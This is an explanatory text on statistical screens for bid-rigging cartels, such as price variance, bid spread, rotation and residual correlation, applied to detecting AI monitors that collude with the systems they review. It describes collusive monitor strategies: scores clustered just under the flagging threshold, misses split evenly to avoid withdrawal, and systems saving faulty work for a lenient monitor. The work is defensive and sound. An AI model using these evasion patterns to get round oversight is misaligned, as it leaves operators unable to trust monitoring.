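The variance screen began with a cartel that sold frozen fish to the Defense Personnel Support Center, a US military purchasing office in Philadelphia. A court convicted several defendants of rigging bids, and the sentencing hearing produced unusually good data. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) used the average weekly price that the office paid for perch fillets from January 1987 to September 1989, along with the monthly price of fresh perch, a good measure of the sellers' costs.

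The cartel collapsed in the summer of 1988, after reports of an investigation. The economists treated the weeks between 9 July and 20 September as a transition and compared the periods before and after it. The *coefficient of variation* in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Perch, per pound | During the cartel | After the cartel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $3.54 | $2.97 | −16% |
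| Standard deviation of price | $0.078 | $0.283 | +263% |
| Coefficient of variation of price | 2.2% | 9.5% | +332% |
| Mean cost | $0.72 | $0.77 | +7% |
| Standard deviation of cost | $0.114 | $0.173 | +52% |
| Coefficient of variation of cost | 15.8% | 22.4% | +42% |

After the cartel ended, the price fell by 16%, but its standard deviation more than tripled. Costs also became more variable, but far too little to explain the increase in price variation. Relative to their means, costs varied about seven times as much as prices during the cartel and only a little over twice as much afterwards. The screen's main practical advantage is that an authority can measure the variation in prices without knowing anything about costs. But if costs are stable, prices set without collusion will be stable too.

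Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the screen to prices from 279 petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. The data came from company fuel cards, so a station had no price on days when nobody used one there, and they filled the gaps statistically. They reasoned that a cartel would consist of neighbouring stations, so they searched for clusters with high average prices and low variation, but found none. The highest coefficient of variation in the city was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas the collapse of the perch cartel had raised the coefficient for perch prices more than fourfold.

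Abrantes-Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this result is hard to interpret, because the stations may have been competing or the screen may have missed a cartel. They ended their paper unsure whether screening for conspiracies was a good use of an agency's scarce resources. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari report a more encouraging test by two economists at the Italian competition authority. The economists found that the screen would have detected two known cartels, one in motor fuel and one in baby food and personal care products. That is evidence that the screen can detect collusion, but a test on known cartels is less informative about false alarms.

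### Measuring the spread of bids

The perch screen follows one price over time. A buyer can also measure the spread of the bids within a single tender. *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) does this for 584 Swiss road-building tenders. Four cartels had rigged 299 of them, and the other 285 dated from after the cartels had collapsed or an investigation had opened.

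In the formulas below, a tender has *n* bids with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The lowest bid is *b*₁ and the second lowest is *b*₂. The last two columns give the average value in Huber and Imhof's data.

| Screen | Formula | Rigged tenders | Competitive tenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | *s* / *m* | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| Kurtosis | *n*(*n* + 1) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)) × Σ((*b*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*)⁴ − 3(*n* − 1)² / ((*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)) | 1.50 | 0.07 |
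| Skewness | *n* / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) × Σ((*b*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*)³ | −0.58 | 0.27 |
| Relative distance | (*b*₂ − *b*₁) / standard deviation of the losing bids | 2.69 | 0.83 |

In an invented tender with bids of 100, 104, 105 and 106 thousand francs, the coefficient of variation is 2.5%, so the bids are close together overall. Kurtosis, which is high when most bids lie near the mean and one or two lie far from it, is 2.2. Skewness is −1.4, and it is negative because the stray bid is the low one, as one would expect if the losing bids are cover bids. The relative distance is 4, which is the 4,000-franc gap between the winner and the next bid divided by the losing bids' standard deviation of 1,000 francs.

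The relative distance can detect a gap between the winning bid and the losing bids, which the coefficient of variation cannot. A cartel wants its losing bids to look competitive, but it also needs a safe gap to ensure that the chosen firm wins, whereas honest bidders have no reason to leave one.

### Combining the screens

No single screen perfectly separates rigged tenders from honest ones, so Huber and Imhof used machine learning to combine the screens. They compared the *lasso*, a regression that estimates the probability of collusion and drops predictors that add little, with an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several algorithms, including neural networks. They trained both on a random three-quarters of the tenders, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

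Both methods classified 84% of tenders correctly. When Huber and Imhof left out the two most useful screens, the coefficient of variation and a close variant of the relative distance, accuracy fell only to 83%, because the remaining screens overlap with those two enough to replace them.

Each method flagged a tender if it estimated the probability of collusion at 50% or more. Raising this cut-off to 70% reduced false alarms to about 10% of honest tenders, but the methods then missed about 30% of the rigged ones. About half the tenders in the data were rigged. If only one tender in 20 were rigged, about 23% of the tenders that the ensemble flagged at the 50% cut-off would be rigged.

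Huber and Imhof therefore suggest judging a market by the share of its tenders that the method flags. They would consider opening an investigation if the method flagged more than half in a given period, and analyse the market further if it flagged 20–50%. The same approach would help an AI operator. An honest pair with a 15% chance of being flagged each month would be flagged in six or more months of a year only about 0.5% of the time. That figure assumes the months are independent, but a monitor's blind spot lasts from one month to the next.

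### Cartels with honest outsiders

The cartels in Huber and Imhof's data included every firm that bid. When an honest outsider also bids, that one independent bid can restore most of the variation that the cartel removed. In tenders from the Swiss cartels in See-Gaster and Graubünden, Wallimann and colleagues found that the coefficient of variation averaged 3.7% when every bidder colluded, 7.8% when outsiders also bid, and 10.1% under competition.

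The method calculates each screen for every possible group of three or four bids in a tender. A tender with six bids contains 20 groups of three and 15 groups of four. If four of the six bidders are colluding, one of the groups of four contains only their bids, and its coefficient of variation should be very low. The method records the minimum, maximum, mean and median of each screen across the groups and passes them to a random forest, an algorithm that takes a majority vote among many decision trees. For groups of four, the minimum coefficient of variation averaged 3.2% in tenders with both a cartel and outside bidders, compared with 6.2% in competitive tenders.

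The table compares the error rates of the two studies. They refer to tenders, not to pairs of firms.

| Method and data | Correct | Honest tenders flagged | Rigged tenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Imhof, lasso | 83.8% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Huber and Imhof, ensemble | 84.0% | 14.6% | 17.2% |
| Wallimann and colleagues, all bidders colluding, with group screens | 82.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
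| At least six colluders plus outsiders, without group screens | 76.6% | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| At least six colluders plus outsiders, with group screens | 81.8% | 21.2% | 15.1% |
| At least two colluders plus outsiders, without group screens | 61.2% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| At least two colluders plus outsiders, with group screens | 64.5% | 38.0% | 32.3% |

The group screens help, but less than a simulation had suggested. In that simulation, Wallimann and colleagues added five honest bids to each tender of the Ticino cartel, and the group screens raised accuracy from 76% to 86%. Real cartels react to outsiders, and the firms in See-Gaster sometimes decided to compete when they expected many outsiders to bid.

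A screen that works in one setting can also fail in another. An earlier Swiss rule flagged any tender with a coefficient of variation below 6% and a relative distance above 1. It caught 85% of the Ticino cartel's tenders, but only 33% of the tenders in which the See-Gaster and Graubünden cartels faced no outside bidders. *Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) tested a combination of many screens on confirmed cartels of different types in different countries. Accuracy was 70–84%, compared with 97% when the method was trained and tested on a single cartel.

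Screening is harder still when nobody knows whether a cartel exists. Wallimann and Sticher (2023), in *On suspicious tracks*, trained models on the known Swiss cartels and applied them to 1,818 tenders of the Swiss Federal Railways. Depending on the method and the cut-off, the models flagged between 2.6% and 10.9% of these tenders. The models had misclassified about one in five tenders from the known cases, so they could have flagged this many even if there were no cartel.

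An operator of AI monitors would face the same difficulty, because it has no pairs of monitors and systems known to have colluded on which to train a detection model. It could instruct some monitors to favour one system and train the model on their scores, but monitors that collude without being told to might behave differently. For now, simple screens that the operator can check by hand seem a better choice.

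### Scores that ignore severity

An honest monitor's suspicion scores should rise with the severity of a fault, much as prices in a competitive market rise with costs. The operator can test this by planting cases whose severity it has already graded.

Suppose it plants five items with faults graded from 1 (minor) to 5 (dangerous), and two monitors score them as follows.

| | Grade 3 | Grade 1 | Grade 4 | Grade 2 | Grade 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
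|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 62 | 35 | 78 | 51 | 90 | 63.2 | 21.7 | 34.3% |
| Second monitor | 44 | 46 | 45 | 47 | 43 | 45.0 | 1.6 | 3.5% |

The first monitor misses only the most minor fault. The second misses all five, scoring each just below the threshold of 50. If both sets of scores were independent draws from normal distributions with equal spread, the second set would be this much narrower than the first only about once in 12,000 comparisons.

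The number of misses already makes the second monitor suspect, and the spread of its scores helps explain them. A monitor with a complete blind spot would probably give these items very low scores, such as 5 or 10, because it would detect nothing wrong. A monitor that favours work resembling its own might take 20 points off every score. That would change the first monitor's scores to 42, 15, 58, 31 and 70, which are just as spread out as before. Neither explanation fits the second monitor's five scores very well, because they all fall between 43 and 47.

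The coefficient of variation suits prices better than suspicion scores, because it divides the standard deviation by the mean. A strict monitor that scored the five items 88, 91, 90, 92 and 89 would have a coefficient of only 1.8%, even though it would flag all five. The operator should therefore treat low variation as suspicious only when the scores are also below the threshold, just as the Louisville search required high prices as well as low variation.

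A more direct measure is how much the score rises with each grade of severity. A straight line fitted to the first monitor's scores rises by 13.7 points per grade, while one fitted to the second monitor's scores falls by 0.8. This slope has a parallel in the perch data, where prices followed costs more closely after the cartel ended. The slope is also a fairer test than the spread, because an honest monitor *should* give similar scores to five equally severe faults.

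The other formulas are less useful for a single pair. Skewness and kurtosis are almost the same for the two monitors, and five scores are too few to measure either reliably. The relative distance is more useful when several monitors score one item. If three give a planted case 70, 72 and 74 and the fourth gives it 40, the relative distance is 15. The gap has a different cause from one in a tender. The three high scores agree because honest monitors recognised the same fault, and the low one could come from a colluder or a monitor that failed to understand the case.

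The group method could help detect a monitor that colludes on only some of its work. Pooling the ten scores in the table hides the five compressed ones, because the pooled coefficient of variation is 32%, almost as high as the honest monitor's 34%. But the lowest coefficient among groups of four scores is 2.8%, compared with 24.5% for the honest monitor alone. Part of that difference is due to chance, because ten scores contain 210 groups of four and five scores contain only five. The operator should compare the minimum with that of honest pairs with the same number of scores.

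The reason a colluding monitor would compress its scores is less clear. It sets scores alone, so it can change them without consulting anyone. But it needs a score below 50, and if someone later rechecks a serious fault, a 45 is easier to defend than a 5. The best evidence that reviewers behave this way comes from human auditors.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

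To find out what the auditors should have reported, the researchers had independent engineering colleges visit the same places and measure the same pollutants. They call these visits *backchecks*. The table compares the two sets of readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, in factories that stayed under the old system.

| Particulate reading | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
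| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

In this pattern, called *bunching*, far too many values lie just on the favourable side of a limit. Bunching alone does not prove that anyone lied, because factories might clean up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most of them could barely meet. But in either case the backchecks would have bunched too, and they did not. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

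The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backchecks found. They had no reason to make clean factories look dirtier, so more likely some of them never took the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but doing one properly cost around 40,000 for a typical factory. Writing down a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring. An AI monitor that skims its work could also produce a narrow band of scores, so this pattern may mean that the monitor has stopped looking rather than that it is hiding what it found.

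The researchers assigned about half of the factories at random to a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
- The engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of readings, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

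The reform made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. The factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations in response, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. The state government adopted the reform in January 2015, according to a later summary of the work of Duflo and colleagues.

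The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The changes also did not end the false reporting. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

### Testing for scores just under the threshold

Auditors in Gujarat resemble AI monitors more closely than fish sellers do, because the auditors inspected someone else's work and reported on it. For a threshold of 50, a natural band to examine is 40 to 49. The operator should choose the band before looking at the record, as with the dividing date for a monitor's misses.

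In the example deployment, an honest monitor misses 10% of planted cases. Suppose half of those misses score in the 40s. An honest pair would then average one such score a month among its 20 planted cases, and would have four or more in only about 1.6% of months. The share of misses that fall in this band is also evidence, in addition to the number of misses. If an honest pair has five misses, there is only a 3% chance that all five are in the 40s.

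Ordinary work is harder to test because the operator does not know which items are faulty. The operator can still compare the scores just below the threshold with those just above. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a pair has 14 scores between 45 and 54, 12 of them below 50. If each score were equally likely to be on either side, 12 or more would be below about 0.6% of the time. But most ordinary work is sound, so honest scores of 47 will be somewhat more common than 52. The operator should therefore base the expected share below 50 on the same monitor's scores for other systems. It could also follow Duflo and colleagues and have a different monitor rescore a random 20% of the work.

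A monitor must know roughly where a threshold is to aim just below it. The operator can test for this by telling the monitor that the threshold has moved from 50 to 60. A monitor that scores honestly has no reason to change its scores. If scores that used to be in the 40s move into the 50s, the monitor is choosing them for their effect.

### Innocent causes of compression

Some monitors use only a few of the available scores. A monitor that scores in round numbers might give most doubtful items a 40, which would put them all in the band from 40 to 49. Another might use only three scores, such as 10, 45 and 90. The operator can detect this by listing the distinct scores the monitor has given. A coarse scale should also affect all five systems alike, so it cannot explain why one system's scores are compressed and the others' are not.

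Low sampling randomness is another possible cause. A language model normally chooses each word partly by chance, and operators can reduce the role of chance to make its answers more consistent. The monitor will then give nearly the same score each time it reads the same item, but its scores should still differ between items. Suppose that differences in severity give a monitor's scores a standard deviation of 20 and chance adds an independent standard deviation of 8. The total standard deviation is 21.5, and removing chance reduces it only to 20. The effect is much larger if the planted cases are near-copies, because chance may then be the main source of variation. Reducing the randomness could make an honest monitor's scores on such cases almost identical.

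The most difficult case is an honest monitor that is unsure. If it can't assess a kind of work well, it may give everything a score around 45, which shows some doubt without raising an alarm. Its scores will then cluster just below the threshold regardless of severity, like those of the second monitor in the example. Comparing a monitor's scores across systems helps only if the systems do similar work. If the scores rise by 14 points per grade on four systems and not at all on the fifth, the monitor may be colluding with the fifth, or the fifth may be the only one that writes in a programming language the monitor assesses poorly. The operator can avoid this confusion by planting the same kinds of fault, in the same languages, under all five names.

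## Screens for rotation

When colluding firms take turns winning contracts, each firm's record can look normal, because honest firms also win some and lose others. The evidence is in how the wins are distributed across the group. Switzerland's competition authority, COMCO, lists it as a warning sign when the same suppliers always take part but a different one wins each time.

### Why colluders share out the wins

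A cartel member that agrees to lose a contract wants something in return. If the members cannot safely pay one another, the usual reward is a later contract, according to *Screening for Bid-rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2017). The members therefore have to keep track of who has won, and this makes their wins more even than chance would. If four equally good firms compete for 20 contracts, there is about a 40% chance that one of them will win eight or more, which a cartel whose members expect equal shares would not allow.

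The order of wins can also be too regular. When equal firms compete, the last winner is as likely as any other firm to win the next contract, but in a rotation it is less likely to win because it has just had its turn.

### The See-Gaster case

Imhof and his co-authors developed their method for COMCO, which wanted to find cartels without waiting for an informer. They started with no prior information about collusion and used data on 282 road-building contracts that a Swiss canton had awarded between 2004 and 2010. 138 firms had submitted about 1,500 bids for these contracts.

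They began with the coefficient of variation and the relative distance, the two measures of spread explained earlier. Neither showed a period in which bidding looked unusual across the whole market. They then searched for a smaller group in four steps:

1. They marked a contract as suspicious only if its bids were close together *and* the winner was well clear of the rest. This left 80 contracts.
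2. They listed the firms that had bid on at least a tenth of those contracts. There were 17, and two stricter definitions of a suspicious contract produced the same 17.
3. They counted how often these firms met on suspicious contracts, which led them to a group of six. One firm had bid on 17 such contracts, and another member of the group had bid on 16 of the same ones.
4. They mapped the contracts and found that the six were jointly active mainly in one region.

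The table shows the group's record on the 21 suspicious contracts in that region. A win by a consortium of two members counts for both.

| Firm | Bids | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left the market in 2006) | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 17 | 3 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 |
| 6 | 16 | 5 |

The five firms that stayed in the market have 21 wins between them, split 3-3-5-5-5. On its own, this even split is weak evidence of rotation. If the five firms had equal chances of winning and each win were independent, the split would be at least this even about 13% of the time.

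The economists therefore also looked at how the firms bid against each other. They rescaled each bid *b* in a tender to (*b* − lowest bid) / (highest bid − lowest bid), so that the winner gets 0 and the highest bidder gets 1, and plotted the rescaled bids of two firms at a time. Competing firms should sometimes both bid low, but these pairs almost never did. This was partly inevitable, because the economists had selected contracts with a clear winner. The more informative finding was that any two firms had covered for each other about equally often, as if they were returning favors.

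COMCO opened an investigation in April 2013 and raided the firms. It fined the cartel about 5 million francs in total for rigging hundreds of tenders between 2002 and mid-2009 (COMCO, *WEKO büsst Strassen- und Tiefbauunternehmen*, 2016). Eight firms had taken part, and one escaped a fine because it was the first to confess after the raids. Switzerland's contribution to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022) reports that every firm the screen had identified was guilty. The screen had missed two members, one that had no bids in the data and one that bid too rarely to stand out.

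In *B-6808/2016* (2025), Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court upheld the finding against one of the firms but reduced its fine, partly because the appeal had taken nine years. The ruling is under appeal. According to the judgment, the cartel's members met every two to four weeks and marked the projects they wanted on a shared list, with two stars for strong interest and one for weaker interest. The firm with the strongest interest then arranged for the others to protect its bid. This system would not necessarily produce a fixed order of winners, so a search for strict turn-taking could well have failed.

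### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Competing firms can also appear to take turns. A road builder with a full order book might have to hire extra crews for another job, so it bids high and loses until it has caught up. The firm that held the previous contract may keep winning because its machines are already on site. Tests for rotation and market division both have to rule out such cost differences.

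*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) tests for collusion by examining only tenders in which the winning and losing bids were very close. The idea comes from *regression discontinuity*, a statistical method that compares cases just on either side of a cut-off.

For each bidder, let Δ be its own bid minus the lowest bid from a rival, so that a negative Δ means it won. Let *x* be something that the bidder brings to the tender, such as its backlog of unfinished work, or a 1 if it is the incumbent and a 0 if not. The quantity of interest is the jump in the average of *x* at Δ = 0:

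jump = (average *x* of bidders that barely won) − (average *x* of bidders that barely lost).

A competing firm does not know its rivals' sealed bids, so it cannot control whether its own bid lands just below theirs or just above. A large backlog may lead it to bid higher, making it less likely to win. But when bids are nearly tied, chance decides the winner, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have about the same backlog. In a rotation, the colluding firms decide who wins. If they favour whichever firm has waited longest, narrow winners will have smaller backlogs than narrow losers. If they reserve contracts for incumbents, narrow winners will be incumbents more often than narrow losers.

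Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer bid within half a percent of each other in 100 tenders. If the winner of each tender is random, the incumbent should win about 50 and has only about a 0.2% chance of winning 65 or more.

An earlier draft, *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency Patterns to Detect Collusion* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2019), proves that the test has the correct size, meaning it does not flag honest markets more often than intended. Kawai and colleagues applied their tests to municipal tenders in Japan and to school milk auctions in Ohio, where dairies had run a cartel in the 1980s. Researchers have since used the same approach to find evidence of widespread bid rigging in Indonesia, but could not reject competition using data from other countries.

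The test needs near-ties, and a careful cartel may not produce many. Imhof and colleagues note that witnesses in Swiss bid-rigging cases reported that the designated winner usually bid 3–5% below the next firm. A gap that wide would leave few contests to compare. The relative distance is better at detecting such a cartel.

### Following the same firms across tenders

Most cartels don't include every bidder, so an investigator also has to find out which firms belong. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, examine every set of three firms that all bid in at least three of the same tenders. For each of these tenders, they calculate measures of spread from the three firms' bids alone, then take the mean, median, minimum and maximum across tenders. Machine-learning methods use these figures to classify the three firms as colluding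 or competing. The ranges in the table cover four such methods.

| Country | How the buyer picks a winner | Groups classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Lowest bid | 91.9–94.9% |
| Switzerland | Lowest bid | 86.9–90.5% |
| Italy | Bid closest to an average | 84.8–90.1% |

In Japan and Switzerland, this was three to seven percentage points better than classifying tenders one at a time. A single tender can look odd by chance, but the same three firms are unlikely to bid oddly together repeatedly unless something links them. However, half of the groups in each test were colluding. In a market with few cartels, a much larger share of the flagged groups would be innocent, as with Huber and Imhof's tenders.

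The same calculation would be hard to interpret when applied to monitors. Close agreement among three bidders is odd because their costs differ, but three honest monitors should agree when they read the same faulty file. Their agreement would be suspicious only if all three gave the file a low score while the fourth monitor flagged it, and a blind spot shared by the three could also explain that.

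Other screens use only the names of the bidders and winners. Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, look for groups of firms that often bid against each other and seldom against outsiders. To learn what chance would produce, they shuffle bidders among contracts while keeping the number of bids per firm and per contract the same. Their method picked out the Ohio milk cartel. In Georgia, where no cartel had been confirmed, firms in the suspicious groups were about half as likely as others to protest a contract won by another member of their group.

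*Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) examines a different way of sharing the gains. If the winner can pay the losers through subcontracts, or if one owner controls several bidders, some firms never need a turn and keep losing to the same rival. The study covers 200,065 public works contracts in the Philippines from 2017 to 2025. In its chance model, each of the *n* bidders in a tender has a 1/*n* probability of winning. If firms A and B meet in ten tenders with four bidders each, B would win 2.5 of them on average, and seven or more about 0.35% of the time.

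After correcting for the number of comparisons, Villamil and Kertész found 8,728 relationships in which one firm won unusually often against another. They ranked the district offices by the share of contested tenders involving such a relationship. Two of the three offices that officials had referred for bid rigging were among the top twelve for 2023–2025.

But the relationships turned up in 407 of the 564 markets. The chance model assumes that all bidders are equally good, so a firm with lower costs will also seem to have recurrent losers. Villamil and Kertész acknowledge this and say their method cannot establish collusion.

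### Misses shared out among monitors

Monitors have a different reason to rotate. They may not need a reward for letting faulty work pass, but an operator may withdraw any monitor with too many misses. Colluding monitors can avoid this by dividing the misses among themselves.

Suppose all four monitors in the example deployment are lenient toward one system, and each misses four of the 20 planted cases that carry that system's name. A rule that flags a monitor for five or more misses would catch none of them. But together they have missed 16 of 80 cases, and honest monitors would miss that many or more only about 0.5% of the time. The operator should therefore test the total for each system as well as the count for each pair of monitor and system.

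If the total is normal, the split may still be too even. Suppose that rechecks of real work turn up 20 misses, and that a random draw had decided which of the four monitors reviewed each item. If all four are equally good, each miss is equally likely to belong to any of them. The probability of an exact 5-5-5-5 split is

20! / ((5!)⁴ × 4²⁰) ≈ 1.1%.

An even split is unusual, but an honest operator would still see one about once in every 94 sets of 20 misses. A 6-5-5-4 split, in any order, is ten times as likely. Two even splits in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of that happening by chance is about one in 8,800. Differences in skill between the monitors cannot explain the pattern, because they make an even split less likely.

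To include nearly even splits, the operator can use a *chi-square test*, which adds up the squared differences between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The operator looks for values that are too small, rather than the large values investigators normally look for.

The order of the misses provides another test, because strict turn-taking never produces two misses in a row by the same monitor. If chance determines which monitor misses, each miss has a 25% probability of repeating the previous monitor. Twenty misses contain 19 consecutive pairs, so the probability of no repeats is 0.75¹⁹, or about 0.4%. Monitors that decide case by case, as the See-Gaster firms did, would probably produce some repeats, and the operator would then have to rely on the totals.

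A mathematical result shows why operators may need to examine monitors jointly. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers bidders that base their bids on a shared random signal, redrawn each round. Each bidder's own history then has exactly the same statistical properties as under competition, so a test that uses only that history will flag a colluder no more often than an honest bidder, however much data it has. A test that compared two bidders detected the collusion every time. In the paper's model, colluders also earn more by bidding alike than by taking turns, so some groups of colluding monitors may not rotate.

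### Faulty work on one monitor's watch

In another arrangement, only one monitor passes the system's faulty work. The system submits sound work when the other three are on duty and saves its faulty work for the colluding monitor. The other three would then have excellent records, because they would hardly ever see a real fault from that system.

An *exact binomial test* can detect whether a system's faulty submissions cluster on one monitor's watch. Suppose four monitors are each on duty for a quarter of the submissions, and rechecks find 24 faulty ones. Each monitor should have received about six. A given monitor would receive 12 or more by chance only 0.7% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the four would is about 3%. That result justifies a closer look but little more.

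The count has to include faulty items that the monitors passed, so the operator cannot get it from the monitors' own flags. Another reviewer has to recheck either all the work or a random sample drawn at the same rate for every monitor. Planted cases don't help here, because the operator decides when they arrive.

### A jump at the flagging threshold

The regression-discontinuity test can also be applied to monitoring, with the flagging threshold as the cut-off. If the threshold is a score of 50, an honest monitor has no reason to treat the step from 49 to 50 differently from the step from 48 to 49. Items that barely pass and items that barely get flagged should therefore be alike in every respect, including who wrote them, how long they are and what part of the software they change.

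Suppose one monitor gave 60 items a score of 45–49, just below the threshold, and another 60 a score of 50–54, just above it. One system wrote 21 of the items below the threshold and nine of those above. By *Fisher's exact test*, which suits small counts, the probability that chance alone would put 21 or more of that system's 30 items on the passing side is about 1%. The test for bunching would not detect this pattern, because it compares the total number of scores on each side of the threshold, and here the totals are equal.

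The operator should also check scores further from the threshold of 50. If the system writes safer code than the others, its share of items should decline gradually as scores rise, with no sudden drop at 50. A round threshold can also mislead, because a monitor might give a default score of 50 to files it cannot read properly. The items on either side of the threshold would then differ for reasons unrelated to coordination. A threshold of 53 would avoid this.

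### When rotation is innocent

Much of the software that distributes work is designed to rotate it. A scheduler may send the first item to monitor A, the second to B, and so on, while a load balancer sends the next item to whichever monitor is least busy. If faulty items arrive in a steady stream, the misses will be spread evenly because the work is. Schedules can also make it look as if a system is waiting for a colluding monitor. If a system makes its riskiest changes at night and one monitor always works nights, most of the faults will go to that monitor.

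Random assignment removes these explanations. Villamil and Kertész had to assume that every bidder had an equal chance of winning, although firms choose which tenders to enter and differ in their costs. An operator can give every monitor an equal chance of receiving an item by drawing one at random each time, and can then calculate how often any pattern of assignments should occur. If the odds are unequal, for instance because one monitor is slower, a computer can simulate the draws 10,000 times and count how often the result is as extreme as the real one. Both calculations require a record of each assignment and the odds behind it.

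If the operator draws the monitor at random only after the system has submitted its work, the system cannot hold back faulty work until a colluding monitor is on duty. An excess of faulty work under one monitor would then have to come from chance or from a leak in the assignment process. To test whether a system would wait for a particular monitor, the operator can instead assign monitors to whole shifts at random and let the system see who is on duty. That gives a colluding system an opportunity to pass bad work, so the operator should have a second monitor check everything during the trial.

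Rotation tests also need at least two monitors, each judged on its own record. Four copies of one model, like bidders with a common owner, have no need to reward each other with turns. They would spread misses among themselves only to protect their individual records, and they would have no reason to do so if the operator judged all four together.

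## Testing whether a monitor's misses are independent of whose work it reviews

The screens for spread and rotation barely account for how hard each case is. A more direct test estimates how often an honest monitor would miss cases of a given difficulty, then checks whether knowing whose work it was still helps predict the misses. Economists developed this kind of test for bids, with costs in place of difficulty. Abrantes-Metz lists two robust predictions of competitive bidding: bids should reflect costs, and different firms' bids should be independent of one another, given costs and the strength of competition.

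### Losing bids that ignore costs

A cover bid only has to lose, so the firm submitting it has no reason to estimate the job's cost. Porter and Zona (1993) used this idea in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* to examine bids for state highway contracts on Long Island, New York. On most jobs, several cartel members bid instead of taking turns. One submitted a serious bid and the rest submitted phony higher ones.

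Porter and Zona estimated one statistical model of which firm bids lowest and another of how all the bids rank, as Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, explain. If nobody is colluding, costs should have the same weight in both. In models of this type, firm *i* bids lowest with probability

exp(*bx*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*bx*ⱼ),

where *x*ᵢ measures the firm's cost and *b* is the weight on it. Removing the winner and applying the formula to the remaining firms gives each one's probability of coming second. Suppose three firms are 10, 20 and 40 miles from a job, and *b* is −0.05 per mile. The nearest firm should win 55% of the time. When it does, the firm 20 miles away should take second place 73% of the time. If both losers are submitting cover bids, it might do so only half the time.

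On Long Island, costs helped explain the bids of firms outside the cartel and the ranking of those bids, but did not explain the ranking of the cartel's higher bids. Porter and Zona could make this comparison only because some firms had stayed out of the cartel.

The equivalent for a monitor is to run the earlier check of scores against severity separately on the items it flagged and the items it passed.

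Porter and Zona later studied the Ohio school milk cartel, where a firm's costs depended mainly on the price of raw milk and the distance to the school. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari report that even after allowing for such factors, some firms' decisions about whether to bid were too closely related to be due to chance. The cartel members' bids were also too highly correlated.

### Two firms' unexplained bids

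With Bajari and Ye's tests, an investigator can search a whole market without first naming suspects. In the study mentioned earlier, they applied the tests to road maintenance in Minnesota and the Dakotas and ended with two suspicious pairs among eleven main firms. The contracts were for seal coating, which gives a worn road a new surface of oil and crushed rock. The data covered 450 bids on 138 contracts from 1994 to 1998, all with an engineer's cost estimate.

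The first step was a regression that explained each bid, as a fraction of the engineer's estimate, by the facts that the bidders could see:

bid / estimate = *b*₀ + *b*₁(own distance) + *b*₂(own backlog) + *b*₃(rivals' free capacity) + *b*₄(nearest rival's distance) + *b*₅(experience in the state) + residual.

It also had a separate constant for each contract and each main firm, and both distances were in logarithms. The results made economic sense. Doubling a firm's distance from the job raised its bid by about 3% of the estimate, and a firm that had used all its capacity for the season bid higher than one that had used none, by about 17% of the estimate.

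The *residual* is the part of a bid that the regression leaves unexplained. Two outcomes are *conditionally independent* if they carry no further information about each other once one takes the known facts of the case into account. For bids, this means that one firm's residuals should not predict another's. Bajari and Ye let each main firm have its own coefficients on distance and capacity, then calculated the correlation *r* between two firms' residuals on the *n* contracts where both had bid. Fisher's test converts it into

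*z* = √(*n* − 3) × ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

If the true correlation is zero, *z* falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Four of the 23 pairs of firms that had met on at least four contracts failed the test.

| Firms | Shared contracts | Correlation of residuals | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 67 | −0.52 | −4.66 |
| 1 and 2 | 15 | −0.74 | −3.32 |
| 5 and 14 | 10 | −0.70 | −2.28 |
| 6 and 7 | 7 | −0.79 | −2.12 |

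About one in 23 honest pairs should fail the test by chance. Bajari and Ye set aside all but the pair of firms 2 and 4, because the others seldom bid against each other and, according to people in the industry, worked in different parts of the market. They note that cover bidding could produce a negative correlation, since one firm has to bid high when the other bids low.

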